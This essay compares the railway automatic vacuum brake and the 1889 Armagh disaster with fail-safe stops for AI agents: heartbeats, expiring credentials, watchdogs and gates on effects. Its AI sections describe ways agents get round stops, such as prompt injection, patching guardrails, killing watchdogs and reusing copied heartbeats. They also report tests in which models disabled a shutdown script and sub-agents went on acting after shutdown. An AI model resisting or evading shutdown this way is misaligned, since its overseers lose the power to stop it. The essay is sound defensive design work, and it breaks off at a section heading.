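# Stopping AI agents when a signal is lost: the railway vacuum brake as a design model

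## How the automatic vacuum brake works, and what an AI agent consists of

The automatic vacuum brake uses atmospheric pressure to push blocks against a train's wheels. A device on the locomotive keeps the brakes off by drawing air out of a pipe that runs the length of the train. If air gets into the pipe, on purpose or by accident, the brakes go on in every vehicle. Railways in Britain, and in countries that followed British practice, relied on this brake from the end of the nineteenth century until compressed-air brakes replaced it in the second half of the twentieth.

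A train with an automatic vacuum brake can keep moving only while the vacuum in its brake pipe is maintained, and it stops when the vacuum is lost. Designers can apply the same rule to an AI agent, which is an AI model joined to a program that lets it act through tools over many steps, such as sending messages, changing files or spending money. The agent can act only while it keeps receiving a fresh signal from its controller, the person or system entitled to let it continue or to stop it. The brake is a good place to start because its workings are easy to follow on paper, and because British and Irish railways used the opposite design alongside it for years while government inspectors recorded the results.

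### Two ways to use a vacuum

In the first decades of railways, it took several people to stop a train. The driver whistled, and guards riding in vans with hand brakes wound them on when they heard it. Arthur Peel, a member of Parliament, described one result in an 1879 debate recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Two years earlier, a London and North Western train travelling at 40 miles an hour had 1,500 yards' warning of a gap in the track, but still entered it at six miles an hour. People who examined the wheels straight afterwards found some tyres cold, some lukewarm and some hot, because four men had put on their brakes at four different moments. Peel wanted a continuous brake, which one person on the engine can apply along the whole train.

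The vacuum brake did this with a pipe and atmospheric pressure. Air at sea level presses on every surface with about 14.7 pounds per square inch, enough to hold up a column of mercury 30 inches high. Railway gauges measure how far the pressure has fallen below that level, in inches of mercury. Zero inches of vacuum means ordinary air, 30 would mean no air at all, and most British companies settled on 21. Wells (2012) explains in *Train Brakes*, a set of notes for locomotive crews on two Welsh railways, that a vacuum cannot pull on anything, so the vacuum brake is really an air brake that works at atmospheric pressure.

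In the earlier simple vacuum brake, the pipe held ordinary air while the train ran. To brake, the driver turned on steam to draw the air out. Atmospheric pressure then squeezed a collapsible cylinder on each vehicle like a concertina, and the cylinder pulled on the brake rods. Letting the air back in released the brake. The system was cheap and easy to understand, and it worked nearly every time.

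The pipe in this brake was full of air when the train was running normally, so the brakes did nothing if a hose came off and let air in. The driver might learn of the failure only on trying to stop. According to Railway Wonders of the World's *Stopping Trains by Atmospheric Pressure*, if the ejector (the steam device that draws out the air) had a fault or the pipe leaked, the driver could apply the brake only with reduced power or not at all.

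In the automatic vacuum brake, by contrast, a vacuum in the pipe holds the brake off, and air entering the pipe applies it. George Westinghouse, the American better known for the compressed-air brake, patented an early version on 31 December 1872. It kept a vacuum in one pipe while the train was running, and each car had its own vacuum chamber. If air entered that pipe, by accident or by intention, it opened a connection from the chamber to the brake cylinder, which applied the brake. Westinghouse's version needed three pipes and a rather complicated valve. The form that spread in Britain needed only one pipe, and a valve with a single moving ball on each vehicle.

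### Following the air through the train

The Vacuum Brake Co. sold the British form of the brake and described it well in *The Vacuum Automatic Brake*, an undated booklet for railway customers. After an engine backs on to a row of coaches, the crew joins the hoses between the vehicles and seats the last hose, at the tail of the train, on an airtight plug. This forms one closed pipe, called the train pipe, from the engine to the last coach.

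The driver opens a valve that sends steam to the ejector. The steam leaves a nozzle at great speed and passes through a cone, carrying the surrounding air with it out through the chimney. The ejector has no moving parts apart from its control valves, which is one reason steam railways liked vacuum brakes. Engines usually had two ejectors in one casing. The large one emptied the pipe quickly to release the brakes, while the small one used much less steam and ran all the time to remove the air that always leaked in through hoses and joints.

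Each coach has an upright cylinder beneath it with a piston inside. The space below the piston opens straight into the train pipe. The space above it, the vacuum chamber, connects to the pipe only through a hole that a small brass ball can close. When the ejector draws air from the pipe, air leaves the lower space directly, while air from the chamber pushes the ball aside to escape. When the flow ends, the ball rolls back down a slight slope onto its seat and closes the hole. The piston now has the same low pressure on both faces, so it sinks under its own weight and the brake blocks hang clear of the wheels, leaving the train free to run.

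To brake, the driver moves a handle that lets air into the train pipe. The air reaches the underside of every piston but cannot reach the top, because it presses the ball on to its seat. With air below and very little above, each piston rises and pulls the blocks against the wheels through rods and levers.

The brake's force depends on how much air the driver lets in. In the makers' example, a gauge with two needles shows 10 inches of vacuum left in the train pipe and 20 inches in the chambers, and the 10-inch difference applies the brake with about half its power. For an ordinary station stop, they advised reducing the vacuum in the pipe by only 5 to 10 inches, then restoring it slowly as the train came to rest, to avoid a jerk. This did not use up the reserve in the chambers, so a driver halfway through a gentle stop could still make an emergency one.

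Holding a half-application steady was harder. With the older valves, the driver had to balance the air coming in against the ejector drawing it out. Later equipment, such as the diesel railcar gear in *Vacuum Brakes*, had a "lap" position that shut the train pipe off from both the outside air and the pump. Wells warns crews that in this position nothing removes the air that leaks in, so the brake slowly tightens. That error is on the safe side. Leaving the handle at lap with the brakes off is more dangerous, because air may get into the vacuum chambers and weaken the next application. The ejector that holds the brakes off also maintains the vacuum reserve needed to apply them, and that reserve needs topping up until the driver brakes.

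Drawing the air out of the pipe again releases the brakes, but they release fully only if the vacuum in the pipe matches the reserve in the chambers. The Great Western Railway used 25 inches of vacuum, while most companies used 21. When another company's engine took over a Great Western train, the chambers might still hold 25 inches while the new engine could manage only 21 in the pipe. The four-inch difference kept acting on the pistons, and the brakes dragged. Staff then had to walk along the train and pull a release cord on every vehicle, which moved the ball off its seat and let air into the chamber. They also used the cord to release the brakes when moving coaches without an engine.

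For a full application, the driver moves the handle all the way over. The sudden change of pressure also opens a valve in the guard's van, which lets in more air near the tail. The guard can also press that valve down by hand, and The Vacuum Brake Co. promised that this would stop the train even with the engine under full steam. In many coaches, the passengers' alarm let in air too. Anyone with access to the pipe could therefore stop the train alone, but no one could keep it running without a working ejector and an intact pipe.

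If a coupling breaks and the train separates, the hoses pull apart and air fills both halves of the brake pipe. The small ejector keeps drawing air from the front half, but it is meant to deal with leaks and can't keep up with an open hose. The rear half has no engine, but each vehicle in it still has a piston with its own vacuum chamber above. When air enters below the piston, the vehicle brakes without anyone having to notice the break or send a command.

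The makers said the air travelled at seven miles a minute, a little over 600 feet a second, which would carry it down an ordinary passenger train of the period in about a second. On long trains the last vehicles braked noticeably later than the first, and in bad cases the resulting shove and pull broke couplings. The makers also advertised a stop from 50 miles an hour in 200 yards and 17 seconds, with twelve four-wheeled coaches on dry, level track. They chose those conditions to sell the brake, though the distance and time are consistent with steady deceleration.

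The automatic action had one exception, between the engine and its tender, the vehicle behind it that carries coal and water. The vacuum chambers on these two vehicles had a separate pipe to the ejector. If the engine and tender parted, air entered this pipe as well as the train pipe, so the vehicle that had come away from the rest of the train had air on both sides of its pistons and no brake. One remedy was a special coupling with a ball in each half. As the halves separated, the inrush of air forced each ball on to its seat and sealed the pipe. Wells's own advice is to take good care of the coupling. This exception matters because the design depends on the reserve vacuum surviving the break that triggers the brake.

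### The force on one piston

The force on a piston is its area multiplied by the difference in pressure between its two faces:

$$F = A\,(p_{\text{below}} - p_{\text{above}})$$

A piston 18 inches across has an area of π × 9², or about 254 square inches. If the chamber holds 21 inches of vacuum and the train pipe is full of air at atmospheric pressure, the pressure difference is 21 inches of mercury, or about 10.3 pounds per square inch. The force on the piston is then 254 × 10.3, or about 2,600 pounds. If the driver has destroyed only half the vacuum in the pipe, the difference is 10.5 inches and the force is about 1,300 pounds. The force that reaches the wheels also depends on the levers between them and the piston.

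The same piston in a simple vacuum brake, with the atmosphere permanently on its other side, would give the opposite figures.

| Vacuum in the train pipe | Force, simple brake | Force, automatic brake |
|---|---|---|
| 21 inches | about 2,600 lb | none |
| 10.5 inches | about 1,300 lb | about 1,300 lb |
| none (hose off, or pipe open) | none | about 2,600 lb |

The two brakes can be equally strong. They differ in the bottom row, which is the row an accident produces.

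The rising piston compresses the thin air above it, so the vacuum in the chamber falls below the 21 inches used in the sum. At 21 inches of vacuum, that air has a pressure of about 9 inches of mercury. If the piston's stroke reduces the space by a tenth, the pressure rises to 10 inches, the vacuum drops to 20, and the full force falls to about 2,500 pounds. If the stroke reduces the space by a quarter, the vacuum drops to 18 inches and the force to roughly 2,250 pounds. Designers therefore made the chamber much larger than the space taken up by the stroke, either by adding a separate tank or by wrapping the chamber round the outside of the cylinder. The sum also leaves out friction and the weight of the piston.

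Low pressure always limited the vacuum brake. Wells gives a cylinder pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch for compressed-air brakes and 10 for vacuum brakes, so a vacuum cylinder has to be far bigger to do the same work. In Westinghouse's automatic air brake, which followed the same safety rule, pressure in the pipe held the brake off and losing that pressure applied it.

### What the automatic brake cost, and who objected

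The simple brake used steam only while the driver was braking, but the automatic brake used it for the whole journey because the small ejector had to keep removing the air that leaked in. Making that steam took coal and water, which is partly why the Great Western fitted many engines with a pump driven by the engine's motion instead. The automatic brake also had more machined parts to buy and maintain. Leaks caused more delays too. A train with the simple brake could run for weeks with a leaky hose before anyone noticed, but the makers of the automatic brake told drivers not to start with less than 18 inches of vacuum on the gauge, so a leak could hold up the train.

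Sir Henry Tyler, a former chief inspector of railways, thought this an advantage because a driver would discover a faulty brake when trying to start the train rather than when trying to stop it. Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter on the dispute from about 1879, quotes him at length. Tyler had sided with Westinghouse by then, and his opponents used this against him, but his argument holds regardless of his allegiance.

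In the 1879 parliamentary debate, Colonel Makins, who had a connection with one of the railway companies, said an automatic brake cost about £60 for an engine and £27 to £30 for every other vehicle, before fitting. For his own railway, that came to between £75,000 and £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for upkeep. Another member counted nearly 4,000 locomotives and more than 30,000 passenger carriages in the country. At Makins's prices, equipping them all would have cost about £1.1 million before fitting, if none already had the brake.

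Hardly anyone admitted that money was the obstacle. Makins said that his directors would pay once they were sure of having the best brake. The London and North Western, one of the largest companies, objected to the principle of a self-acting brake. Its chairman, Richard Moon, had reportedly told shareholders that nobody in his senses would risk a train with one. One of its directors, a Mr Hick, said in the same Hansard debate that long mechanical experience had made him distrust all automatic machinery. He said that material might have a hidden flaw, and that he preferred machines that needed the eye of a careful man. Another speaker described a Scotch express with a broken axle, whose driver judged it safest to keep the train taut and bring it gently to a stop, a choice that a driver cannot make if the brake comes on by itself.

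Viscount Sandon, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, which oversaw the railways, suspected a simpler motive. He said it was only human nature for directors to be shy of telling shareholders that spending £80,000 on brakes would reduce their dividend. The chapter from 1879 gives another explanation for the London and North Western, whose locomotive superintendent was part inventor and part owner of the brake the company was fitting.

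People raise Hick's objection against automatic stops of every kind. He was right that the automatic brake would sometimes fail, and would sometimes stop a train that should have gone on. But the simple brake was made of the same hoses and castings, with the same hidden flaws, and even a careful man watching it could do nothing once the hose was off. Hick compared the automatic brake with a man who might not fail, but the actual choice was between two brakes that would both sometimes break.

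In August 1877 the Board of Trade asked the railway companies for brakes that would act by themselves in an accident, but it could not compel them to comply. Four years later, according to an answer in Hansard, 11 per cent of passenger carriages met its conditions, and seven of the ninety companies had adopted brakes that did. Hansard records the minister telling the Commons as late as May 1888 that the Board had no power to require any particular brake. The simple brake's good record also discouraged change. In 1879 the same Catskill Archive chapter had argued that a brake that works ninety-nine times in a hundred makes disaster certain, because people come to trust it, and had predicted that a major catastrophe would end the use of non-automatic brakes.

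### Armagh, 12 June 1889

The Armagh train disaster happened ten years later, in the north of Ireland. The main source is Major-General C. S. Hutchinson's report to the Board of Trade, made less than a month afterwards and transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002).

An excursion train left Armagh at about a quarter past ten that morning for the seaside at Warrenpoint. Most of the passengers were Sunday school children. The train had 15 vehicles, two more than the driver had expected, and a simple vacuum brake throughout. The driver had never driven on that line. He first said that 15 vehicles were too many, then changed his mind and declined the help of a second engine. The line out of Armagh climbs for about three miles, mostly at 1 in 75. The engine stalled about 200 yards short of the top.

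The man in charge, a railway clerk named Elliott, decided to divide the train. The engine would take the first five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. The driver was holding the train with the vacuum brake, with five or six inches of vacuum in the pipe. William Moorhead, a porter acting as guard, uncoupled the brake pipes between the fifth and sixth vehicles. Air filled the pipes, which on a simple-brake train released every brake. The driver could reapply the brakes on the front five vehicles. The rear ten, full of people and on a steep hill, now depended on one hand brake in the last carriage and some stones the men had put behind the wheels.

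For a moment both parts stood still. Then the driver, trying to start, let his engine roll back a foot or so. The front part bumped the rear, whose wheels crushed the stones. Elliott and a guard tried but failed to stop the rear carriages, which ran back about a mile and a half down the hill, reaching perhaps 40 miles an hour. The crew of the next passenger train, coming up the same track, saw the carriages in time to brake to about five miles an hour before the collision.

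By 8 July, the date of Hutchinson's report, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 had been injured. Later accounts give 80 deaths.

Hutchinson blamed the accident only partly on the vacuum brake. He took a similar train to the same hill and found that the hand brake in the last carriage could hold ten vehicles even when the front part bumped them. He concluded that either the guard had not screwed the brake fully on or a passenger in that compartment had meddled with it, and he held Elliott most responsible. Six officials faced charges but none was convicted, and a jury acquitted Elliott at a retrial, as The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* recounts. The choice of engine and driver was also at fault, as was the decision to let the second train leave before the first had cleared the line.

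He was definite, though, that with an automatic continuous brake the collision would "in all human probability have been prevented". When Moorhead parted the pipes, the brakes on the rear ten vehicles would have stayed on, or gone on if they were off, and no bump from the front would have moved them. Hutchinson did not test this, as he did the hand brake, but it follows directly from how the ball valve works. The vacuum in the chambers eventually leaks away and releases the brake, so an automatic brake would not have held the carriages on that hill indefinitely, but it only needed to hold them for the few minutes in which people were deciding what to do.

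The collision tore the second train's engine from its tender and parted the train behind the horse-box, the first vehicle after the tender. The simple vacuum brake was then useless, and both parts, the tender with the horse-box and the other five vehicles, ran back down the hill towards Armagh. The driver and guard, bruised and shaken, stopped them with hand brakes after about a quarter of a mile.

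Nothing broke at Armagh until the trains collided. Someone deliberately separated the brake pipes as part of ordinary but unwise railway work, and the brake was designed so that this released it. The people there knew the brake well enough, but they were in a hurry, and the design required them to remember that dividing the train would also disable its brakes.

Hansard records that six days after the accident the minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, broadly accepted a member's figures showing that 18 per cent of the rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous brake, and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the conditions of 1877. According to Hansard, he read Hutchinson's conclusion to the Commons on 2 August when he moved a bill, and the Regulation of Railways Act became law that summer. It gave the Board of Trade power to order passenger railways to use continuous brakes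 that met a list of conditions. One condition, in the Irish Statute Book's text, is that the brake must come on by itself if anything interrupts its working along the train. Parliament prescribed that behaviour and left the choice of brake to the companies; a minister told the Lords, according to Hansard, that five existing designs complied. The change still took time; Hansard records that in September 1893 the Highland Railway had trains without automatic brakes, and the Board had just extended its deadline to the end of the year.

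### What "fail-safe" means

Engineers call a design like the automatic brake fail-safe. Railway people had long used the word freely, but Peacock (1968) remarked in a British Rail research paper, *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, that nobody had ever defined it precisely. Here, a system is fail-safe if its designers have arranged it so that any failure they expect leads to the less harmful state.

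That definition covers only the failures that designers expect. The designers of the automatic brake expected hoses to part and ejectors to lose steam, and either failure applies the brakes. But if a brass ball sticks away from its seat, it lets air into the chamber, and that vehicle then has no brake, whatever happens in the pipe. A fail-safe system can therefore still fail dangerously, in ways its designers did not or could not provide for. The definition also requires that a "less harmful state" exist. A train can usually reach one by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

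The usual way to get this behaviour is to require energy to let the system run, but none to stop it. On many railways, a wire has to raise the arm of a signal to show "clear", and if the wire breaks, the arm drops to "danger" under its own weight. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods up, and if the power fails, the rods fall into the core and shut down the reaction. Factory emergency-stop buttons generally work by breaking a circuit that must carry current for the machine to run, so cutting the wire to the button also stops the machine. If the button worked by sending a current, the same cut would disable it, and nobody would find out until they needed it.

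All these arrangements have the drawback that the railway directors disliked. They need a constant supply of steam or current, and an interruption stops the machine even when nothing else is wrong with it.

### The parts of an AI agent

The model at the centre of an AI agent is a large trained neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot delete a file or pay a bill by itself. A second part, the agent program, is ordinary software that runs the model and holds its accounts. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are operations the program can perform, such as searching the web or running a command. When the model's output contains a request for one of these operations, the program performs it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. An agent may repeat this loop thousands of times.

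Many tools use services that require a credential (a key or token) before carrying out a request. An agent may also start sub-agents, which run their own loops and do part of the work, sometimes on other machines. A sub-agent with its own copy of a credential may keep working after the agent that started it has stopped, much as the rear carriages at Armagh kept moving without an engine.

Two common computing mechanisms, heartbeats and leases, can serve the same purpose as the vacuum. A heartbeat is a message sent at regular intervals, so the receiver can tell that something is wrong if one is due every ten seconds and none has come for thirty. A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. A service that accepts a credential for one minute at a time will refuse it in the second minute unless it has been renewed, even if nobody has noticed a problem. A stop button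 that sends the agent a command works like the simple vacuum brake, because it needs a working connection when somebody presses it.

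## Choosing where the stop acts and who sends the signal

Most parts of the vacuum brake have a counterpart in an AI agent. The comparison is useful mainly for showing the differences, because software designers have to deliberately build in several functions that followed from physics in the railway brake.

| Part of the brake | Counterpart in an agent | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ejector | Program that issues heartbeats for the controller | An ejector cannot pump today for tomorrow; a program can sign tomorrow's heartbeats today |
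| Vacuum in the train pipe | Fresh heartbeat or unexpired lease | Nobody can copy a vacuum; anyone can copy a message |
| Hoses between vehicles | Connection to each sub-agent | An open hose keeps the brakes on; a sub-agent left off the heartbeat runs freely |
| Vacuum chamber and ball | Stored key and clock at each service | An empty chamber means no brake; a missing key means refusal |
| Atmospheric pressure | Check that refuses by default | The designer has to build it |
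| Piston and brake blocks | Refusal of a request | Brakes slow a moving train; a refusal leaves earlier effects in place |
| Guard's valve | Second person able to withhold the signal | The valve works on any train; a second controller needs a place in the design |
| Release cord | Manual override | The cord frees one vehicle; an override setting may free every agent at once |

Atmospheric pressure is the hardest part of the vacuum brake to replace, because software has no similar force that acts without anyone supplying it. A program keeps running until something ends it, so losing a heartbeat changes nothing unless other software is checking for it, and that software can crash too. The designer therefore needs a point where doing nothing amounts to a stop. A bank's payment service is one such point, because it does nothing for a caller without a valid credential.

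The other large difference is that a heartbeat can be copied. A vacuum exists only where an ejector maintains it, but an agent, or anyone listening on the network, can record a heartbeat and replay it an hour later. A usable heartbeat therefore has to carry the time it was sent and its sender's identity in a form that nobody else can forge.

### Five places for the stop

A designer can put the stop in any of five places, or in several at once.

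| Place | What stops | What keeps running | Could the agent interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's requests, if its output complies | Agent program, sub-agents and all accounts | Yes, by producing different text |
| Watchdog that ends the process | Agent program on one machine | Sub-agents elsewhere, and requests that services have already accepted | Yes, if it can reach the watchdog or start another copy |
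| Credentials that expire | New requests to services that check them | The model, local work, and anything using other credentials | Only with another credential, or by altering a service's clock |
| Gate on effects | Every effect that has to pass the gate | The model's computation, and effects by any other route | Only by another route, or through a flaw in the gate |
| Chips that need a licence | All computation on those chips | Programs on other processors, and models on unlicensed chips | Only by moving to other hardware or obtaining licences |

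The easiest way to write the stop is to instruct the model to finish if a minute passes without a heartbeat signal from the controller. But a model works on the text in its input, and a missed heartbeat adds nothing to that text. The agent program has to detect the gap and write it into the input, and the model then has to comply. The input also includes web pages and emails that the agent reads, and one of them may tell the model to carry on, which is an attack known as prompt injection. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) told an agent to ignore authentication errors. With only guardrails to stop it, the agent kept using its tools after its authority had ended.

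Guardrails are checks on a model's input and output, and they usually run inside the agent program. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that this location is a problem however good the checks are. An agent that can run code in its own program can replace the guardrail library or patch the function that does the checking. It may also get the same result through a tool that the guardrail does not cover. They also cite tests in which models disabled a shutdown script. An instruction to stop is still useful because it may let the agent finish cleanly, but another mechanism has to guarantee the stop.

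A watchdog is a separate program that ends the agent program when a heartbeat fails to arrive. It needs no cooperation from the model, and it saves the cost of running a model that can no longer do useful work. But ending the agent program does not necessarily stop the sub-agents it started. Deochake describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software, each with a credential that lasts an hour. The assistant begins to produce faulty repairs, and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents continue to change and release software until their credentials expire. When Deochake tried a smaller version with five workers, they kept calling their tools after the program directing them had ended.

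The watchdog also has to act to stop anything, so if it crashes, the agent keeps running. An agent that can run commands under the same user account may also be able to end the watchdog, or start a second copy of itself that the watchdog does not cover. Putting the watchdog on another machine, or under an account the agent cannot use, blocks the easier ways of getting around it but does not solve the problem of the sub-agents.

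### Which way the heartbeat travels

Watchdogs usually check for a heartbeat from the program they watch. This is the right way to detect a crash, but a signal that gives the program permission to run should not come from the program itself.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for heartbeats of this first kind. Each agent registers with a status server and declares an interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. It must then send a heartbeat or another message at least once per interval. If 2.5 intervals pass without a message, the server marks the agent "unreachable" and informs whoever is watching. The extra 1.5 intervals allow for one lost message and some network delay. In the draft's example, a web-browsing agent with a ten-second interval last reports at 17:01:39, and the dashboard shows it as unreachable at 17:02:04.

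Losing the signal does not itself stop the agent. The agent may have crashed, but it may also still be deleting files behind a broken network link. To stop it, someone would have to send a command over the link that has just failed. A driver with a simple vacuum brake has the same problem when a hose comes off. The protocol is designed for reporting, and its draft does not claim more than that. An operator can withdraw the credential a suspect agent uses to report to the server, but this only stops the reports and leaves the credentials it uses to act in place.

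A heartbeat sent from the controller to the agent acts as permission to keep running, much as the vacuum in the train pipe holds the brakes off. If the heartbeat stops, the permission ends, and nobody has to work out why before the agent stops.

Signals in both directions are useful, and one system can have both. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that run a smart home. The agents send heartbeats up to a root agent, which marks an agent as unresponsive after it misses two intervals and may then pass its unfinished work to another. The root sends permission down as short leases, and no agent can switch anything on or off without one. The train pipe did both jobs, because a leak in the last coach also showed on the driver's gauge. Software needs a separate signal for each direction, and a designer who has built the upward one may easily assume that the downward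 one exists too.

Designing the agent to stop when the heartbeat is lost is not enough if the agent program checks the heartbeat itself, because the agent is then relied on to stop itself. The service that the agent is trying to use should do the check instead. The agent can pass the heartbeat to the service, provided that it cannot create a valid one itself.

### Credentials tied to a heartbeat

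Deochake's scheme, published in May 2026, works this way and is the closest counterpart to the brake as a whole. A parent agent starts child agents, which may start children of their own. A child can use a service only if it presents a recent heartbeat from its parent.

The scheme uses digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. Only someone with the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The scheme also uses a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint.

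When a parent starts a child named *i*, it computes the child's private key, *s*, from that name and a secret of its own, *d*. It also puts a binding, *b*, into the child's credential. This is a fingerprint of the parent's public heartbeat key, *K*, joined to the child's name:

$$s_i = \text{Derive}(d,\, i) \qquad\qquad b_i = H(K \,\|\, i)$$

The child receives its own key but none of the parent's private keys. The binding ties the child to this parent, so a heartbeat from another parent will not work.

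The parent divides time into numbered periods, which Deochake recommends making ten seconds long. In each period it signs one heartbeat with its private heartbeat key, *k*:

$$n = \lfloor t/\Delta \rfloor \qquad\qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}(k,\; H(K \,\|\, n))$$

Here *t* is the time in seconds, Δ is the length of a period, and *n* is the period's number, which is *t*/Δ rounded down. With 10-second periods, *n* is 100 at 1,005 seconds. The heartbeat is about 168 bytes long, and every child receives the same one over any convenient channel.

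When a child asks a service to do something, the service sends back a random number. The child signs this number together with the heartbeat, using its own private key, and returns the result with its credential. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier exchange is useless. The service then makes four checks:

1. By the service's own clock, the heartbeat's period is recent enough.
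2. The signature on the heartbeat fits the parent's public key, which the service has stored.
3. The binding in the credential fits that key and the child's name.
4. The child's signature covers the random number that the service has just sent.

If any check fails, the service refuses. With an age limit of 30 seconds, or three periods, it accepts the heartbeat from period 100 until its clock reaches 1,040 seconds, when period 104 begins. It needs only the stored key and the clock, and sends no message to the parent, the controller or any central server. Where the scheme extends ordinary web credentials, the service must first verify the issuer's signature on the credential. The parent's heartbeat key and the child's name are not secret, so without this step anyone with a recent heartbeat could forge a matching credential.

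With older kinds of lease, such as those in the lock services that large computer clusters use, a client keeps reporting to a central server, and another machine has to ask that server whether the client's lease still holds. If the machine cannot reach the server, it cannot find out. Deochake's heartbeat is a signed object that any service can verify without asking a central server.

The stored key and the clock serve the same purpose as the vacuum chamber. They let a service that has lost its connection to everything but the agent refuse requests by itself, just as the rear half of a divided train can brake by itself. A coach with no vacuum in its chamber has no brake, but a service that never received the parent's key refuses every request, which is the safer failure. The clock is the weaker part. If it falls behind, old heartbeats look fresh for longer, and if it stops, they look fresh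 for ever, which is equivalent to the brake's brass ball sticking off its seat.

Some of the scheme's weaknesses arise because messages are easy to copy and store. A parent can dependably stop all its children by withholding heartbeats, but this is a poor way to stop only one. Deochake counts it as a way to dismiss one child while its siblings keep working, but every child receives the same heartbeat, so the excluded child needs only a copy from a sibling to continue. A train driver had the same limitation, because letting air into the train pipe braked every coach.

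A parent may also sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned loss of connection, and these heartbeats stay usable after the parent has shut down. The published procedure tests only whether a heartbeat is too old. Read literally, it would accept a heartbeat dated next week and keep accepting it until then. Deochake's tests did reject heartbeats from the future, and implementations should include that check. No similar local check protects against a stolen heartbeat key. The thief can keep signing valid heartbeats until the services receive a message over the network to drop the old key. Deochake assumes that secure hardware will prevent the theft.

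The more basic difficulty is that the parent in this scheme is usually an AI agent itself. Its children lose permission when the operator shuts it down, but until then it keeps issuing permission, even to children it has set to work on the wrong thing. Deochake relies on outside monitoring to detect such cases. A safer arrangement gives the heartbeat key to a small program outside every agent and under the controller's direct control, so that the parent agent needs a heartbeat too.

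An agent can have more than one controller. A train's guard could stop it without the driver's consent, and a service can copy this by requiring fresh heartbeats from two programs, each controlled by a different person. Either person can then stop the agent by withholding a heartbeat, and the agent also stops if either program fails. However, people who have the power to stop a machine may not use it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Automatic heartbeats have the same weakness, because they continue until somebody decides to interrupt them.

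### A gate on every effect

Expiring credentials stop an agent only at services that check them. An agent may also use older services that accept a permanent password, or files and devices that require no credential. A gate covers these too, because it is a separate program that every action must pass through before taking effect, and it can block any of them.

HearthNet has working gates of this kind. Simple programs called device adapters control the home's lights, speakers and other equipment. For each change, the root agent issues a lease that names the agent, the device, the permitted operation, its limits, an expiry time and the version of the shared record used for the decision. The adapter refuses a command if its lease is missing, expired or out of scope, or if the record has since changed. Zhan and colleagues restarted one agent and had it repeat a command from before the restart,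 with the old lease. The system refused the command in all five trials. The test was small, with four agents and about ten devices, and it assumed that agents may crash but do not cheat. The adapters enforce leases exactly, but the root agent that decides whether to grant them is a language model.

The gate has to check permission at the moment an action takes effect, because permission can lapse after approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. The system numbers each state of the agent's authority, and the approval carries the number 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence about the market reduces the agent's trading limit, and the number changes to 42. A gate at the entrance to the queue would already have let the order through, but a gate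 at the exit, where the order would reach the broker, would detect the mismatch and block it. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, but the same reasoning applies to a lost heartbeat.

Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, set out four requirements for a gate that an agent cannot avoid. The gate has to run as a separate process, so that the agent can send it requests but cannot change its code, settings or stored data. That rules out guardrails inside the agent program.

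It also has to decide before each effect takes place, and be on the only path to that effect. Dobrin and Chmiel put most weight on this requirement, and use it to criticise several products released in 2026. Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit both run their checks inside the agent's process, at points where a developer has attached them, so a tool call with no check attached goes through. The Microsoft Authorization Fabric, a design pattern, puts the decision in a separate service, but the agent's own software has to call that service and obey the answer. In each case, whether the check happens depends on the agent's side. Dobrin and Chmiel are comparing these with their own product, but the distinction is sound, and a buyer can test for it by asking what happens when the agent does not call the check.

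The requirement most like the automatic brake is that a gate failure counts as a refusal, whether the gate is out of reach, returns an error or gives an answer with a bad signature. The agent also must not start without a working gate, and it must halt its effects if the gate disappears while it is running. Dobrin and Chmiel shorten this to "no kernel, no agent", kernel being their word for the gate. The rule has the merit Tyler saw in the automatic brake, that a fault shows when somebody tries to start the agent. It also removes the incentive to attack the gate, because disabling the gate would disable the agent too.

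The remaining requirement is a signed record of every approved action, which depends partly on a key that the gate does not hold. The brake had no equivalent. The record does not stop any action itself, but it can expose a failure that the other three requirements miss, where someone has tampered with the gate so that it approves everything. Outsiders can check the recorded approvals against the rules and find any that break them.

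In Dobrin and Chmiel's version, requests pass four checkpoints on the way to the kernel, and any of them can refuse. The checkpoints are in the web server, in the application, at each tool call, and in the library that the agent's software uses to contact the kernel. That library is on the agent's side of the boundary, so by their own argument a hostile agent might alter it, and the outer checkpoints have to work without it. One small function decides whether a call may proceed after the kernel has been failing, and they have a computer-checked proof that it always refuses when it should. The proof does not show that no other path exists, which depends on how each customer has arranged its networks and accounts.

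For most designers, the surest way to close the other paths is to keep the credentials from the agent. If only the gate holds the bank's key, the agent can't get access to the bank by going around the gate. This also combines the two methods, because the gate can require a fresh heartbeat before it uses the key for the agent.

A gate leaves the model running, so the company keeps paying for computation. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel also doesn't filter what the model writes, so an agent with no permission to act can still mislead a person who reads its output. A watchdog can solve both problems by ending the process once the gate has begun to refuse actions. Perez, writing about law, similarly argues that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running in another, and proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping at every site where an agent can be halted. For a single company's agent,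 a reasonable order is to build the gate first, use expiring credentials for whatever cannot go through it, and then add the watchdog and the written instruction. Neither the watchdog nor the written instruction should be the only safeguard against a payment after the signal is lost.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

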